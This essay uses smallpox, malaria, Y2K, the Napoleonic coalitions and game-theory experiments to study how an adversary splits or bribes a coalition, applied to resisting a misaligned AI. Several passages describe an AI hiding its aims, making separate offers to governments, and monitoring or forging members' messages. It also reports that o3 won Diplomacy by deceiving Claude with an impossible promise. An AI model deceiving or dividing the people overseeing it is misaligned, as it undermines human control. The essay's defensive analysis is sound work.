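In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a worldwide eradication campaign to the World Health Organization (WHO). *A Pox on Your Narrative*, Manela's history of the campaign's Cold War politics, describes how little happened at first. The United States was paying for a campaign against malaria and did not want to promote a Soviet idea. For several years the smallpox program had an annual budget of $100,000 to $200,000 and a staff of five to cover much of the developing world. The Americans changed their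 minds in 1965, when the Vietnam War was damaging their reputation and President Lyndon Johnson wanted a cheap, uncontroversial way to show international cooperation.

A properly funded campaign began in 1967, when smallpox was killing about 2 million people a year. It cost $98 million, and the United States contributed the most money. The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly 2 billion doses of vaccine. Manela attributes the partnership partly to the leaders' lack of interest in the campaign once they had approved it, which let health officials on both sides work together without interference. The WHO could also take the credit, which neither superpower would have conceded to the other.

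The WHO's own leaders were reluctant to pursue smallpox eradication. The director general, Marcolino Candau, feared that a second failed eradication campaign, after malaria, would ruin the organization's credibility. When rich countries complained about the size of his 1967 budget, he offered to cut the smallpox funding.

The smallpox virus had no animal host in which to survive between human outbreaks. Almost everyone who caught it without immunity developed a visible rash, and only people with symptoms could pass it on. An effective vaccine had existed since 1796, and the virus had never evolved resistance to it. For practical purposes, smallpox was therefore a passive hazard, even though most microbes can adapt.

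These weaknesses made it possible to stop the disease without vaccinating everybody. The campaign at first aimed to vaccinate the whole population of the affected countries, but this proved impractical. Its staff switched to surveillance and containment, also known as ring vaccination, in which health workers look for new cases, isolate the patients and vaccinate the people living around them. Suppose that each patient would infect 5 people without intervention, and that health workers protect 9 out of 10 of them in time. Each patient then infects only 0.5 others on average, so an outbreak of 100 cases shrinks to fewer than 1 after seven rounds of infection. The method would work much less well against a disease that people spread before they look ill.

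The smallpox campaign's staff also kept working during wars in Nigeria, Bangladesh and the Horn of Africa, often by negotiating access with both governments and rebels. Eradicating smallpox did not threaten either side's aims.

Some people resisted vaccination. Campaign staff used persuasion, payment, legal pressure and occasionally force, including a night raid in India on the home of a tribal leader who believed his religion required him to refuse. Studies found that traditional beliefs did not predict resistance well. People were often suspicious because they associated vaccinators with a government that taxed and conscripted them. Manela found no organized movement against the campaign in any country where it worked.

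### A partner with a weapons program

While Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate smallpox, the Soviet military was preparing to use it in war. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) reports that a military institute near Moscow at first worked on better immunization against smallpox, then in the 1960s was assigned to make weapons from viruses, including smallpox. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the smallpox weapon as perhaps the most powerful the program had produced by the early 1970s.

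The campaign itself may have supplied the virus. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the weapons program, moved to the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he says KGB agents went to India with a Soviet medical team and brought back a highly virulent strain, which became the military's main smallpox weapon. Orent (2002) notes that African strains killed about 10 percent of the people they infected, while the deadliest strains from India and Bangladesh killed close to 50 percent. Alibek's account is that of one defector, who had not yet joined the program when the agents went to India.

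The weapons program may also have started an outbreak. In August 1971 a young woman fell ill on a research ship in the Aral Sea, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons on an island, and she took smallpox home to the port of Aralsk. Ten people caught the disease and three died before health workers stopped the outbreak with quarantine and mass vaccination. Soviet authorities did not report it to the WHO, although an international agreement required them to. Tucker and Zilinskas think a weapons test was the likely source. Russian officials say the woman probably caught smallpox ashore at one of the ship's stops, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox strain*.

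The secret program broke no treaty at first, because the agreement then in force banned using biological weapons but not making them. In 1975 the Soviet Union ratified a convention banning the weapons themselves, but it continued the program.

The people who made the smallpox weapon had no need to sabotage the eradication campaign, because they stood to gain from its success. Countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone, and a smallpox weapon does the most harm to people without immunity. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared eradication in 1980. Alibek says that Soviet planners soon afterward put smallpox on a list of weapons to improve between 1981 and 1985. So a partner can cooperate fully with a coalition for years and still plan to exploit what the coalition achieves.

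Eradication depended only on Soviet vaccine and on outbreaks being visible and easy to contain, not on Soviet honesty about weapons. The secrecy about Aralsk was still dangerous, because a hidden outbreak that escaped local control could have carried smallpox back into countries that had eliminated it. The campaign got rid of the disease, but laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold samples of the virus.

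### The mosquitoes that adapted

The malaria campaign that took priority over smallpox is a useful comparison because many of the same governments and officials ran both. The WHO launched its Malaria Eradication Program in 1955 with heavy American funding. Malaria parasites need mosquitoes to spread between people, so the plan was to kill the mosquitoes with long-lasting insecticides, chiefly DDT, until transmission stopped. The program spent far more than the smallpox campaign, but by the mid-1960s it was clearly failing, and in 1969 the WHO gave up the goal of eradicating malaria worldwide.

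One major reason was resistance. Manela writes that the massive use of DDT since the Second World War had led to resistant populations of mosquitoes, and that resistance became more common the more DDT people used. If one mosquito in a million is immune to DDT and spraying kills 90 percent of the others in each generation, the ratio of immune to vulnerable mosquitoes rises tenfold every generation. After six generations, about half the mosquitoes are immune. If spraying killed 99 percent, this would take only three generations. Real resistance usually spreads more slowly, because nobody can spray every mosquito and some kinds of resistance harm the mosquito, but thorough spraying still speeds it up.

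Mosquitoes are an evolving hazard, so people who monitor resistance have some chance to switch insecticides before it becomes common. The campaign still failed, and it didn't take opposition from a company or government to make it fail.

The failure also weakens the famous successes as evidence that humanity can cooperate. People who make that argument tend to list the campaigns that worked. Some of the experts who chose smallpox did so because they expected it to be easier than malaria. One wrote in 1962 that worldwide eradication was "almost certainly" possible for smallpox and only "perhaps" possible for malaria. The overall record of cooperation against hazards is therefore less encouraging than a list of successes suggests.

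### Who had to cooperate on Y2K

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Everyone knew the deadline, and the threat would not change in response to repairs. Repairs also mostly benefited the system's owner. A bank that expected to lose $50 million if its computers failed had good reason to spend $10 million on repairs, whether or not other banks did the same. With ozone, by contrast, a country that stopped making CFCs paid the whole cost and got only a share of the benefit.

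Some cooperation was still needed, since a bank with working computers also needs electricity, telephones and customers who can pay. The OECD (1998) described the remaining repair work as "daunting" and reviewed what governments were doing nationally and internationally. But most of the work consisted of organizations fixing their own machines.

The Conversation puts the cost of worldwide preparation for Y2K at around $300 billion, while The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* puts it at nearly £400 billion, roughly twice as much at the exchange rate of the time. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* gives an estimate of £20 billion for Britain alone.

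People still dispute whether the money was necessary. If the bug had been as dangerous as many people thought, countries that did little about it should have suffered. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that some governments expected this, advised travelers to avoid Italy and Russia, and withdrew nonessential embassy staff. When the day came, Italy, Russia and South Korea had little more trouble than the countries that had spent heavily.

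Defenders of the repairs reply that the low spenders had less to fix. The CFO points out that Russia and many developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping with breakdowns. That explanation is weaker for Italy, a large developed economy. Italian companies may have received some repairs free through updates to foreign software, in which case the heavy spenders paid for part of the low spenders' safety.

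Thomas (2017), who led international Y2K work for the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche, argues that the threat was real and that the repairs prevented much worse consequences. He knew the work at first hand, though he also has a professional interest in that conclusion. Some systems did fail, including satellites that stopped working for hours. Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that an official on New Zealand's Y2K commission compared complaints about the cost to resenting a fire insurance premium because the house had not burned down. The comparison supports some spending but does not show how much was sensible. Most likely, the repairs prevented real trouble and many organizations paid too much for them.

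Nobody stood to gain from leaving the Y2K bug in place. Consultants who sold repairs had an interest in exaggerating the problem, whereas DuPont at first had an interest in playing down the threat to ozone. Y2K is good evidence that organizations will meet a deadline when their own money is at risk, but the repair effort had no opponent and needed only a loose coalition.

### What the human opponents change

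All three physical threats were passive, but two of the efforts against them involved people with plans of their own. The critics therefore go too far if they say the famous coalitions never faced anyone who could respond. DuPont's lobbyists anticipated regulation, organized against it and helped to delay it, but the coalition still got the ozone treaty. This case gives some evidence of how much an opponent can reduce a coalition's chances, which cases like Y2K cannot.

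But these opponents were fairly mild. DuPont wanted profits, which it could earn from other products under the treaty. It also had to obey American law, and ozone loss would harm its executives like everyone else. The Soviet weapons makers lost nothing when smallpox disappeared from nature. The Chinese foam makers wanted a cheap ingredient and needed the authorities to overlook them, but they had no reason to want the treaty to collapse. None of these groups needed to destroy the coalition to get what it wanted, or had the power to do so.

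A misaligned AI might resemble DuPont if its goals left room for a deal that people could accept and enforce. If its goals required that nobody be able to shut it down, there might be nothing to offer it comparable to a profitable substitute. The ozone case is better evidence about companies that lobby against AI regulation, since they are much the same kind of opponent as DuPont. It shows that such companies can delay a coalition for years, and that some may change sides once they expect to profit under the new rules.

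## How an adversary splits a coalition

A landlord trying to stop a rent strike could spread a rumor to increase distrust, threaten one tenant separately, and offer some families better terms than others. He could also exploit an existing quarrel. If ground-floor tenants already resent paying for the elevator, he can bring it up at every meeting. He can do all this without being stronger than the tenants combined. How well each tactic works depends on why the tenants were cooperating in the first place.

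### Two games an outsider can spoil

*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) uses two standard games to classify tactics for splitting a coalition. It adds to each game an outsider who does not play but loses if the players cooperate.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes two people to catch, and a hare, which one person can catch alone. Say that half a stag is worth 3, a hare is worth 2, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Both do best if they hunt the stag together, and neither gains by switching if the other doesn't. But a hunter who chooses the hare gets 2 whatever the other does, so hunting the stag is the better bet only if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to join in (3 × 2/3 = 2).

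An outsider can therefore save the stag by cutting one hunter's confidence in the other from 80 percent to 60 percent, without changing what either hunter wants. Doubt does more damage in a large group. If ten hunters must all turn up, and each thinks the other nine will decide independently, each needs to be about 96 percent sure of every other hunter.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation to cheat threatens cooperation. Suppose two states have agreed to stop a weapons program. Each gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat, while a state that cheats alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each state gets more by cheating whatever the other does, so in a single round both cheat. If the rounds continue with no fixed end, cooperation can survive, because a state that cheats loses the other's cooperation in later rounds.

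Suppose each state complies until the other cheats, and after that never complies again. After each round, the probability of another is *d*. A state that always complies earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*). A state that cheats now earns 5 this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good when *d* is one-half or more.

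Posner and colleagues examine tactics that include sabotaging communication, paying bribes and imposing penalties. In the Stag Hunt, a penalty of 0.5 on anyone who hunts the stag raises how confident each hunter must be that the other will cooperate, from 67 percent to 83 percent. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, if a bribe raises the cheater's reward from 5 to 7, cooperation survives only if *d* is at least two-thirds. An adversary could also convince the members that their agreement will soon collapse, which lowers *d*, or forge evidence that one of them has cheated, which would lead the other to retaliate and end cooperation.

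Splitting a group can benefit people outside it. US antitrust authorities offer immunity to the first company that confesses to price-fixing, which gives every member of a cartel a reason to distrust the rest. People could in principle use the same method against AI systems that were working together.

Offering members different terms can split a coalition even when their interests are nearly identical. In *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, Spier and Che (2008) modeled one defendant negotiating with several plaintiffs when going to court has fixed costs. The defendant can get them to settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and the plaintiffs do worse the more of them there are.

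### Why rewards usually work better than threats

Political scientists call a state's attempt to prevent or break up an alliance among its opponents a wedge strategy. Crawford (2011) argues in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* that the wedge strategies with large effects rely on selective accommodation, which means giving concessions to one potential enemy to isolate another. A state that wants to expand can use concessions to persuade others to leave the fighting to someone else, to join the winning side, or to hide. In Crawford's example, Germany gave the Soviet Union a free hand in much of eastern Europe in 1939 and so avoided facing a Soviet alliance with Britain and France. Defenders also use selective accommodation, as Britain did when it tried and failed to keep Italy away from Germany in the late 1930s.

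Threats can backfire because a state that feels threatened looks for protection, and the alliance that the adversary wants to break is the natural place to find it. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022) summarizes a study of six Chinese and Russian attempts between 2013 and 2021 to loosen American alliances. The only clear success was Russia's sale of an air defense system to Turkey, which led the United States to expel Turkey from its F-35 fighter program. China and Russia seemed to prefer rewards but often turned to coercion or subversion when rewards failed. Chinese pressure on Australia pushed it closer to the United States.

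Six cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and the analysts chose American allies that had already attracted Chinese or Russian attention. Still, China and Russia were large states with money, spies and patience, and they mostly failed. Theorists also disagree about whether dividing people benefits the one who divides them. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, describes how Brenton Kenkel questioned the usual view that it does, using a model in which a conqueror demands tribute from several groups.

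*The Power to Divide* (Crawford, 2022), a study of alliance diplomacy around the two world wars, finds that a state trying to split a coalition with rewards does best when its offers are credible, and that its own allies can get in the way. Lee reports Crawford's advice to ask whether the divider can outbid its rival on what the target cares about most, and whether it can deliver without anyone else's consent. *Reassurance, Resolve and Wedge Strategy* (Yang, 2025) treats a concession as a costly signal. An aggressor has to look determined to win one local prize while convincing the third party that it does not want everything.

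In an article summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative, Yasuhiro Izumikawa argues that states use coercion to split an enemy alliance when they see it as a grave danger and lack the means to win one member over with rewards. He tested the idea on American policy toward China and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. According to one analyst in Lee's summary, the United States eventually split the two by applying pressure first and offering rewards later.

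A misaligned AI might have a great deal to offer, such as medical research or a military advantage, and it could make a different offer to each government. But like a human aggressor, it would have to convince each government that its aims were limited. Concealing its aims would help, as would concealing that the offer came from an AI.

An alliance's rules also affect how much a rival can gain by dividing it. NATO decides by unanimity, so a rival that wins over one member, even a very weak one, can block the rest. Crawford warns against copying this model in Asia for that reason. An AI treaty that let any member veto enforcement would have the same weakness. Letting a majority act would make the treaty harder to block, but fewer countries might sign it.

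### When unity is worth the trouble

Splitting a coalition might not matter much if its parts could still win separately. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) model when this is possible. The first side has *m* parts and the second has *n*. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, and *s* is the second side's total strength divided by the first's.

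The two sides fight a series of battles, one part against one part, and each part's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. The first side therefore has odds of *n* to *sm* in every battle. A victory moves the front one step into the loser's territory. The first side wins the war when it is *n* victories ahead and loses when it is *m* behind, so its overall chance of winning is

*q* = (1 − (*sm*/*n*)^*m*) / (1 − (*sm*/*n*)^(*m*+*n*)),

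or *m*/(*m* + *n*) when *sm* equals *n*. If the adversary is a single bloc (*n* = 1), the coalition's chances are as follows.

| Parts in the coalition | Adversary as strong as the whole coalition (*s* = 1) | Adversary one-fifth as strong (*s* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 83% |

Splitting into three makes each part of the coalition weaker, but the adversary must then get three victories ahead instead of one. Against an equal adversary, the coalition's chance of winning each battle falls from 50 percent to 25 percent, which outweighs the benefit of being able to survive more defeats. Against the weak adversary, it falls only from 83 percent to 62.5 percent, and splitting improves the coalition's overall chance of winning. Splitting into three and staying united are equally good when the adversary is exactly one-third as strong as the coalition. Park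 and Tegmark proved more generally that unity is the best choice against any sufficiently strong opponent, and that the chance of winning against such an opponent falls toward zero as the number of parts grows.

The benefit of being divided comes from the assumption that a single-bloc adversary loses the war the first time it falls one battle behind. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because a program with copies running in several countries could lose in one of them and carry on.

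The model also does not let separate parts help each other in a battle, although real allies do this without merging, and it gives a united coalition no extra strength from pooling its members' knowledge. Fighting on home ground makes no difference in the basic version, though Park and Tegmark also give a version in which it does. They support the model with historical examples chosen to illustrate it, which is a much weaker test than a full sample of conflicts would be.

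The adversary in Park and Tegmark's model is the AI industry and its supporters, not a rogue AI. They want to automate people's work without restrictions. The coalition is everyone who stands to lose a livelihood, from artists already losing income to lawyers who may lose it later. The algebra would be the same for a misaligned AI, but nobody knows what value of *s* to use.

The second half of the model concerns whether members choose to unite. Uniting requires each member to give something up now, and any member can veto it. Against an equally strong adversary, going from three parts to one raises the chance of winning by 17.5 percentage points, so a member who values victory at 100 should accept a sacrifice of up to 17.5. A member who believes the adversary is ten times as strong as the coalition will see a gain of only about 6 points, because defeat looks likely either way. One who believes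 it is a fifth as strong will see no gain. An adversary can therefore discourage unity by pretending to be either invincible or harmless, whichever a given member will more readily believe. Members are also less willing to unite if they care little about the future, underestimate the harm or expect to benefit from the adversary's victory.

Sometimes the adversary only needs to intensify an argument that people are already having. Park and Tegmark describe Keep America Beautiful, an antilittering charity created by packaging companies and their associates. Its advertisements told individuals to stop littering. In Park and Tegmark's account, this divided environmentalists who wanted to clean up now from those who thought cleaning up distracted from making less packaging.

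But existing rivalries don't always weaken an alliance. Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, modeled allies who distrust each other while facing a common enemy. The rivalry made them commit more resources and leave less of the fighting to their partners, so they were more likely to win. The weaker allies bore a disproportionate share of the burden, which an adversary might exploit.

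### How Napoleon divided Europe, and when he no longer could

Between 1792 and 1815, other European powers formed seven coalitions against France. In each of the first five, at least one major member made a separate peace.

Prussia left the First Coalition against France in 1795, partly because it wanted its army free to deal with Poland. Spain made peace the same year and allied with France a year later. In 1796 Napoleon, then a general, invaded Italy with 38,000 men against 52,000 from Piedmont and Austria. He kept the two armies apart, forced Piedmont to give up, and then beat the Austrians. In the peace of 1797, France gave Austria most of the Venetian Republic, which had belonged to neither of them.

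Napoleon again used someone else's territory to divide his opponents in the winter of 1805–06. After defeating Austria and Russia at Austerlitz, he let Prussia have Hanover, a German state whose ruler was also the king of Britain. Prussia took it, and Britain declared war on Prussia. Within months, Napoleon offered to give Hanover back during peace talks with Britain, and the Prussians found out. This was one reason they went to war with him in the autumn of 1806. They fought before the main Russian army could reach them, and he destroyed their army in October.

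In April 1807, Prussia and Russia promised to keep fighting France together. In July, after another defeat, Tsar Alexander I met Napoleon at Tilsit, made peace, and agreed to side with him against Britain. Prussia lost about half its territory. When Austria went to war with France again in 1809, Russia was nominally on the French side.

The sixth coalition held together. Napoleon had lost most of a huge army in Russia in 1812, and Prussia and then Austria joined the Russians during 1813. Britain paid subsidies to all three. The allies agreed to avoid battle with Napoleon himself where they could and attack his marshals instead, so they too fought the enemy in parts. In February 1814 Napoleon won several quick victories against separated allied forces in France, and he wrote to the Austrian emperor, his father-in-law, hoping for a separate peace.

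The allies answered in March with the Treaty of Chaumont. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make peace alone. Britain added £5 million in subsidies for the year, and the alliance was to last 20 years. Paris surrendered at the end of the month.

In terms of the two games, the promises gave each member more confidence in the others, the subsidies made staying more profitable, and the 20-year term made the future count for more. But a promise much like the one at Chaumont had lasted less than three months in 1807. By 1814 Napoleon was far weaker, and after so many broken settlements his offers were no longer credible. In late 1813 he had also failed to accept terms that would have left France larger than before the wars. A coalition can more easily resist a weaker adversary whose promises nobody believes, so we can learn less from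 this case about a misaligned AI that is growing stronger and has not yet broken any promises.

In January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against their allies Russia and Prussia. When Napoleon returned to power that March, he found a copy in Paris and sent it to Tsar Alexander. By the usual account, Alexander showed it to the Austrian foreign minister and threw it in the fire. The four powers renewed their alliance, and Napoleon lost at Waterloo in June. The treaty was genuine, and revealing it would have been a good way to divide the allies at almost any other time.

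### What AI systems have managed so far

Napoleon had to write to one emperor at a time, while an AI could hold thousands of conversations at once. Researchers can measure whether those conversations would change anyone's mind.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its prompt made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual mattered less. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

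Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, set up online debates among 900 people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater 64 percent of the time when it had some personal information about its opponent. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people to persuade quiz-takers to choose particular answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was more persuasive than the paid humans, both when it argued for correct answers and when it argued for wrong ones.

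By late 2026 the models in these experiments were well behind the best available, so the results probably understate what current systems can do. But the participants were strangers online with little at stake. A foreign minister deciding whether to leave an alliance has advisers, intelligence reports and a long history with the other members, and few experiments resemble that situation.

The board game Diplomacy is closer in one respect, because winning it depends on making and breaking alliances. Seven players, each running a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private, make promises that are not binding, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Meta's Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning system built for Diplomacy. In 2022 it played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the human players' average, and ranked in the top 10 percent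 of those who had played more than one game.

By 2025 general-purpose models could play the full game of Diplomacy. Alex Duffy of the media company Every ran matches between them and reported that OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, mainly because it was good at deceiving the others. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning with the support of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. o3 persuaded Opus to change sides by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. It then eliminated Opus and won.

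That is a small-scale wedge strategy, built on a promised reward that could never arrive. The promise fooled an AI model in a game among AI players, so this is weak evidence of how governments would respond. It is more relevant to governments that let AI systems advise them or negotiate for them, because an adversary could then try to influence those systems.

### Comparing notes

Members of a coalition may be able to counter these tactics by talking to each other. If the landlord offers one family a discount, the family can tell the neighbors, and if he lies about the organizers, the neighbors can check with them. Napoleon's effort to keep Prussia and Britain apart was working until Prussia discovered that he had offered to return Hanover to Britain.

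*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) tested joint resistance in a game that students played for money. One player, the leader, could take 6 from another, the victim. Half of it was lost, and the leader could give 1 of the remaining 3 to the third player, the beneficiary, in return for accepting the theft. The theft failed only if the victim and the beneficiary both paid to challenge it. Leaders who tried to rob both players in the first ten rounds met joint resistance 69 percent of the time. They learned quickly, and after that about 95 percent of thefts targeted only one player.

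When the groups changed every round and the two potential resisters could not communicate, leaders attempted theft 92.5 percent of the time in the later rounds. Letting the two exchange private, nonbinding messages about whether they would resist cut the rate to 75.3 percent. When the same three people also stayed together for 50 rounds, the rate fell below 45 percent.

The beneficiary's message mattered most. Joint resistance happened 48 to 70 percent of the time when both players signaled an intention to resist, but at most 4 percent of the time when the beneficiary did not signal. So the member the adversary is trying to win over has to speak up, even though that member has the most to gain from staying silent.

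The beneficiary also has reason to fear resisting alone. In nine of the eight-round games that leaders went on to dominate, only the beneficiary resisted the first theft, and in eight of those nine the leader made that player the next victim. Keeping the leader from learning who had resisted raised joint resistance from 8.4 percent to 24.8 percent, even without messages. Members of a coalition might likewise want a confidential way to report an adversary's offers.

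Lee's list of ways for states to protect an alliance includes monitoring and exposing attempts at subversion and helping allies withstand economic pressure. Exposure should work best against lies and forged evidence, which are the problem in the Stag Hunt. It does less against a genuine bribe, because a member tempted by an extra 2 is still tempted after everyone knows about the offer, although the others can then threaten to punish anyone who accepts. In Park and Tegmark's model, better information helps only by correcting members' beliefs about the adversary's strength or their own stake, and an accurate estimate could discourage them.

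Communication in the experiments was also safer than it might be with an AI. Leaders knew that the other two were exchanging messages but could not read or alter them, or send false ones in a partner's name. Cason and Mui point out that real leaders have good reason to monitor what their subordinates say to each other. An AI with access to the members' networks might monitor their messages and also forge replies. The allied ministers in 1814 had a simple protection because they traveled with the armies and could settle matters face to face. Governments could still meet in person, but an AI could approach all of them again while their ministers were traveling.

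## How an adversary buys off members

A coalition's members can expose an adversary's lies, but exposure does less against side payments. A side payment is money or another benefit given to a party to change whether it cooperates. An adversary can often break a coalition with side payments that are tiny compared with the resulting harm, because it pays only the members it needs and nobody compensates the rest.

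### The price of a coalition

Suppose ten states make an agreement. If it succeeds, each state gains 100, including any that leave. If it fails, they gain nothing. If the agreement needs all ten states to succeed, an adversary can make it fail by paying one of them just over 100 to leave. That state ends up slightly ahead, while the other nine lose 900 between them. The adversary has spent just over 100 to destroy 1,000 of value.

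A joint effort's participation threshold is the smallest number of members that must cooperate for it to work. If a coalition of ten states has a threshold of seven, the agreement survives three departures, so the adversary has to buy off four states, for a total of just over 400. In general, the adversary has to buy off *N* − *T* + 1 members of a coalition of *N* with threshold *T*.

These prices assume that all the states have the same stake. If one of the ten gains only 20 from the agreement, and the agreement needs everyone, the adversary will pay that state just over 20.

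They also assume that each state thinks its own decision determines whether the agreement survives. Suppose the threshold is seven, the adversary offers every state 1, and each state expects the others to sell. Each then expects the agreement to fail whatever it does, so it prefers a payment of 1 to nothing. All ten sell, and the adversary destroys 1,000 of value for 10. The agreement could still survive the same offer if three states took the money and the other seven each saw that it would fail without them.

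A cleverer offer works even when states are not pessimistic. Ernesto Dal Bó showed in 2007 that a buyer can capture a committee for almost nothing by making each bribe depend on how everyone else votes, a result described in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2023). In the ten-state example, the adversary would promise each of five states 101 if its departure turned out to be decisive and 1 if it did not. Each of the five then gains more by leaving than by staying, whatever the others do. But when all five leave, only five members remain, and no single state could have saved the agreement by staying. The adversary therefore pays each state only 1, for a total of 5. The offer works only if the states believe the adversary would pay the 101.

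### Contracts that keep a rival out

Economists developed much of this theory to explain why a dominant seller sometimes pays customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. From the 1950s, Chicago School scholars, who doubted that many business practices harmed competition, argued that no seller could profit from doing this just to keep out a more efficient rival.

*Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) describes an experiment in which a monopolist earns 225 from each of two buyers, and each buyer would gain 335 if a cheaper rival entered the market. The monopolist would therefore have to pay a buyer more than 335 to sign an exclusive contract that protects a profit of 225.

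Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley found the gap in this argument in 1991, and Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston developed their model further in 2000. A rival with large fixed costs may need both buyers to make entry worthwhile, in which case signing one buyer to an exclusive contract keeps it out of the whole market. The seller can pay that buyer 336, collect 450 in profit from the two of them, and leave the other buyer 335 worse off with no compensation.

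If the seller has to offer both buyers the same amount, it can't afford 336 each. It can still offer each of them 200 and hope that they don't trust each other. A buyer who signs gets 365 for certain (165 from trading with the monopolist, plus 200). A buyer who refuses gets 500 if the other also refuses and 165 if not, so refusing has the higher expected payoff only if the other buyer is at least 60 percent likely to refuse. This is another Stag Hunt, except that the seller sets the payoff of the safe choice.

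The theory predicts that a seller who can approach the two buyers one at a time will pay almost nothing. The first buyer can see that refusing is useless, because the seller would then pay the other buyer 336. The first buyer should therefore accept 1, and the seller need not pay the other anything.

### What people did in the laboratory

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, had people play a version of this game for money, with one as the seller, two as buyers and no one as the rival. The seller offered each buyer one of four possible payments for exclusivity, and the buyers then decided at the same time whether to accept. One acceptance was enough to keep the rival out, and if both refused, the seller earned nothing.

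The experiment varied three things. The seller either had to treat the buyers alike or could make them different offers. The buyers either could or could not tell each other their intentions before deciding. The seller was either a person or a computer that repeated the offers a person had made in an earlier session, and the buyers knew when they were dealing with a computer.

When the buyers could not communicate, they often failed to refuse together, even if the seller had to treat them alike. Letting the seller make different offers didn't increase exclusion, because the lack of communication already caused most of it. When buyers could communicate and the seller had to treat them alike, they refused together more often, and sellers responded with more generous offers. When buyers could communicate but the seller could treat them differently, the seller turned to offers that were good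 for one buyer and poor for the other, and kept the rival out more often than a seller who had to treat them alike.

Talking helps when buyers are unsure what the other buyer will do. It doesn't help when a seller offers one buyer more than that buyer could ever gain by refusing, because that buyer does better by accepting, no matter what the other one does. Boone and colleagues think the gap between the two kinds of seller appeared because talking made equal offers easier to resist. So the experiment does not show that buyers facing unequal offers would have done better by keeping quiet.

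*Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (Landeo, 2015) reviews this and later experiments. Buyers were more likely to accept an offer from a person than the same offer from a computer, perhaps because they felt that a person who had made a decent offer deserved something in return. This difference may not carry over to bribes from an AI, because the computer had no goals and everyone knew what it was. In *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012), a fourth player took the part of the rival, who earned money only if both buyers refused. Letting this player send the buyers messages reduced exclusion. A coalition might also benefit from hearing from people who would suffer if it failed but have no vote in it.

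Boone and colleagues measured the difference between approaching buyers together and approaching them in turn. In their experiment, 198 students each played 20 rounds, with the payoffs from the example above and no communication.

| How the seller made offers | Rounds in which the rival stayed out | Average cost to the seller when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both at once | 53% | 286 |
| Different offers allowed, both at once | 59% | 254 |
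| One at a time, first offer public | 81% | 248 |
| One at a time, first offer hidden | 74% | 261 |

Approaching buyers in turn worked much better than approaching them together, although in theory a seller who can make different offers should always succeed either way. It was also far from free. The first buyers approached almost never accepted less than 36, and the offers they received averaged over 180. Buyers refused even a last offer of more than 335 over a quarter of the time, although accepting would have left them better off. People in bargaining experiments often turn down money if they think the split is unfair, and sellers seem to have expected this. Pride can lead governments to refuse too, though they have far more at stake than a student earning about €19 for the session. The theoretical prices should probably be treated as a lower limit.

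The evidence on secret offers is mixed. A 2008 version of Landeo and Spier's paper reports that secrecy made it harder for the seller to exclude the rival profitably. Boone and colleagues also ran a version with simultaneous offers in which neither buyer could see the other's offer. The exclusion rate did not change significantly, and the seller paid less than under equal offers. Secrecy could plausibly hinder or help an adversary, because a large public payment to one member may convince the rest that their effort will fail, while a secret payment gives them no chance to match it.

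### Cheap legislators

*Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1994) adapts the exclusive-contract model to explain why legislators sell their votes for so little. In the 1790s, Georgia legislators took bribes of about $1,000 each to sell 35 million acres of state land for $500,000, far below its market value. All but two of those involved lost their seats at the next election. Nearly two centuries later, the congressman Mario Biaggi got three Florida vacations, worth $3,000, for helping to save an enormous dockyard from bankruptcy.

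In the model, voters punish the whole legislature if a bad bill passes, but only the members who voted for it if it fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every legislator loses 50 in support if the bill passes, and each one who voted yes loses 30 if it fails. A lobbyist offers 1 for each yes vote. A legislator who expects the bill to fail will refuse, because 1 does not cover a loss of 30. A legislator who expects it to pass expects to lose 50 either way and may as well take the 1. If all of them expect it to pass, they all take the offer, the bill passes, and each loses 49 overall.

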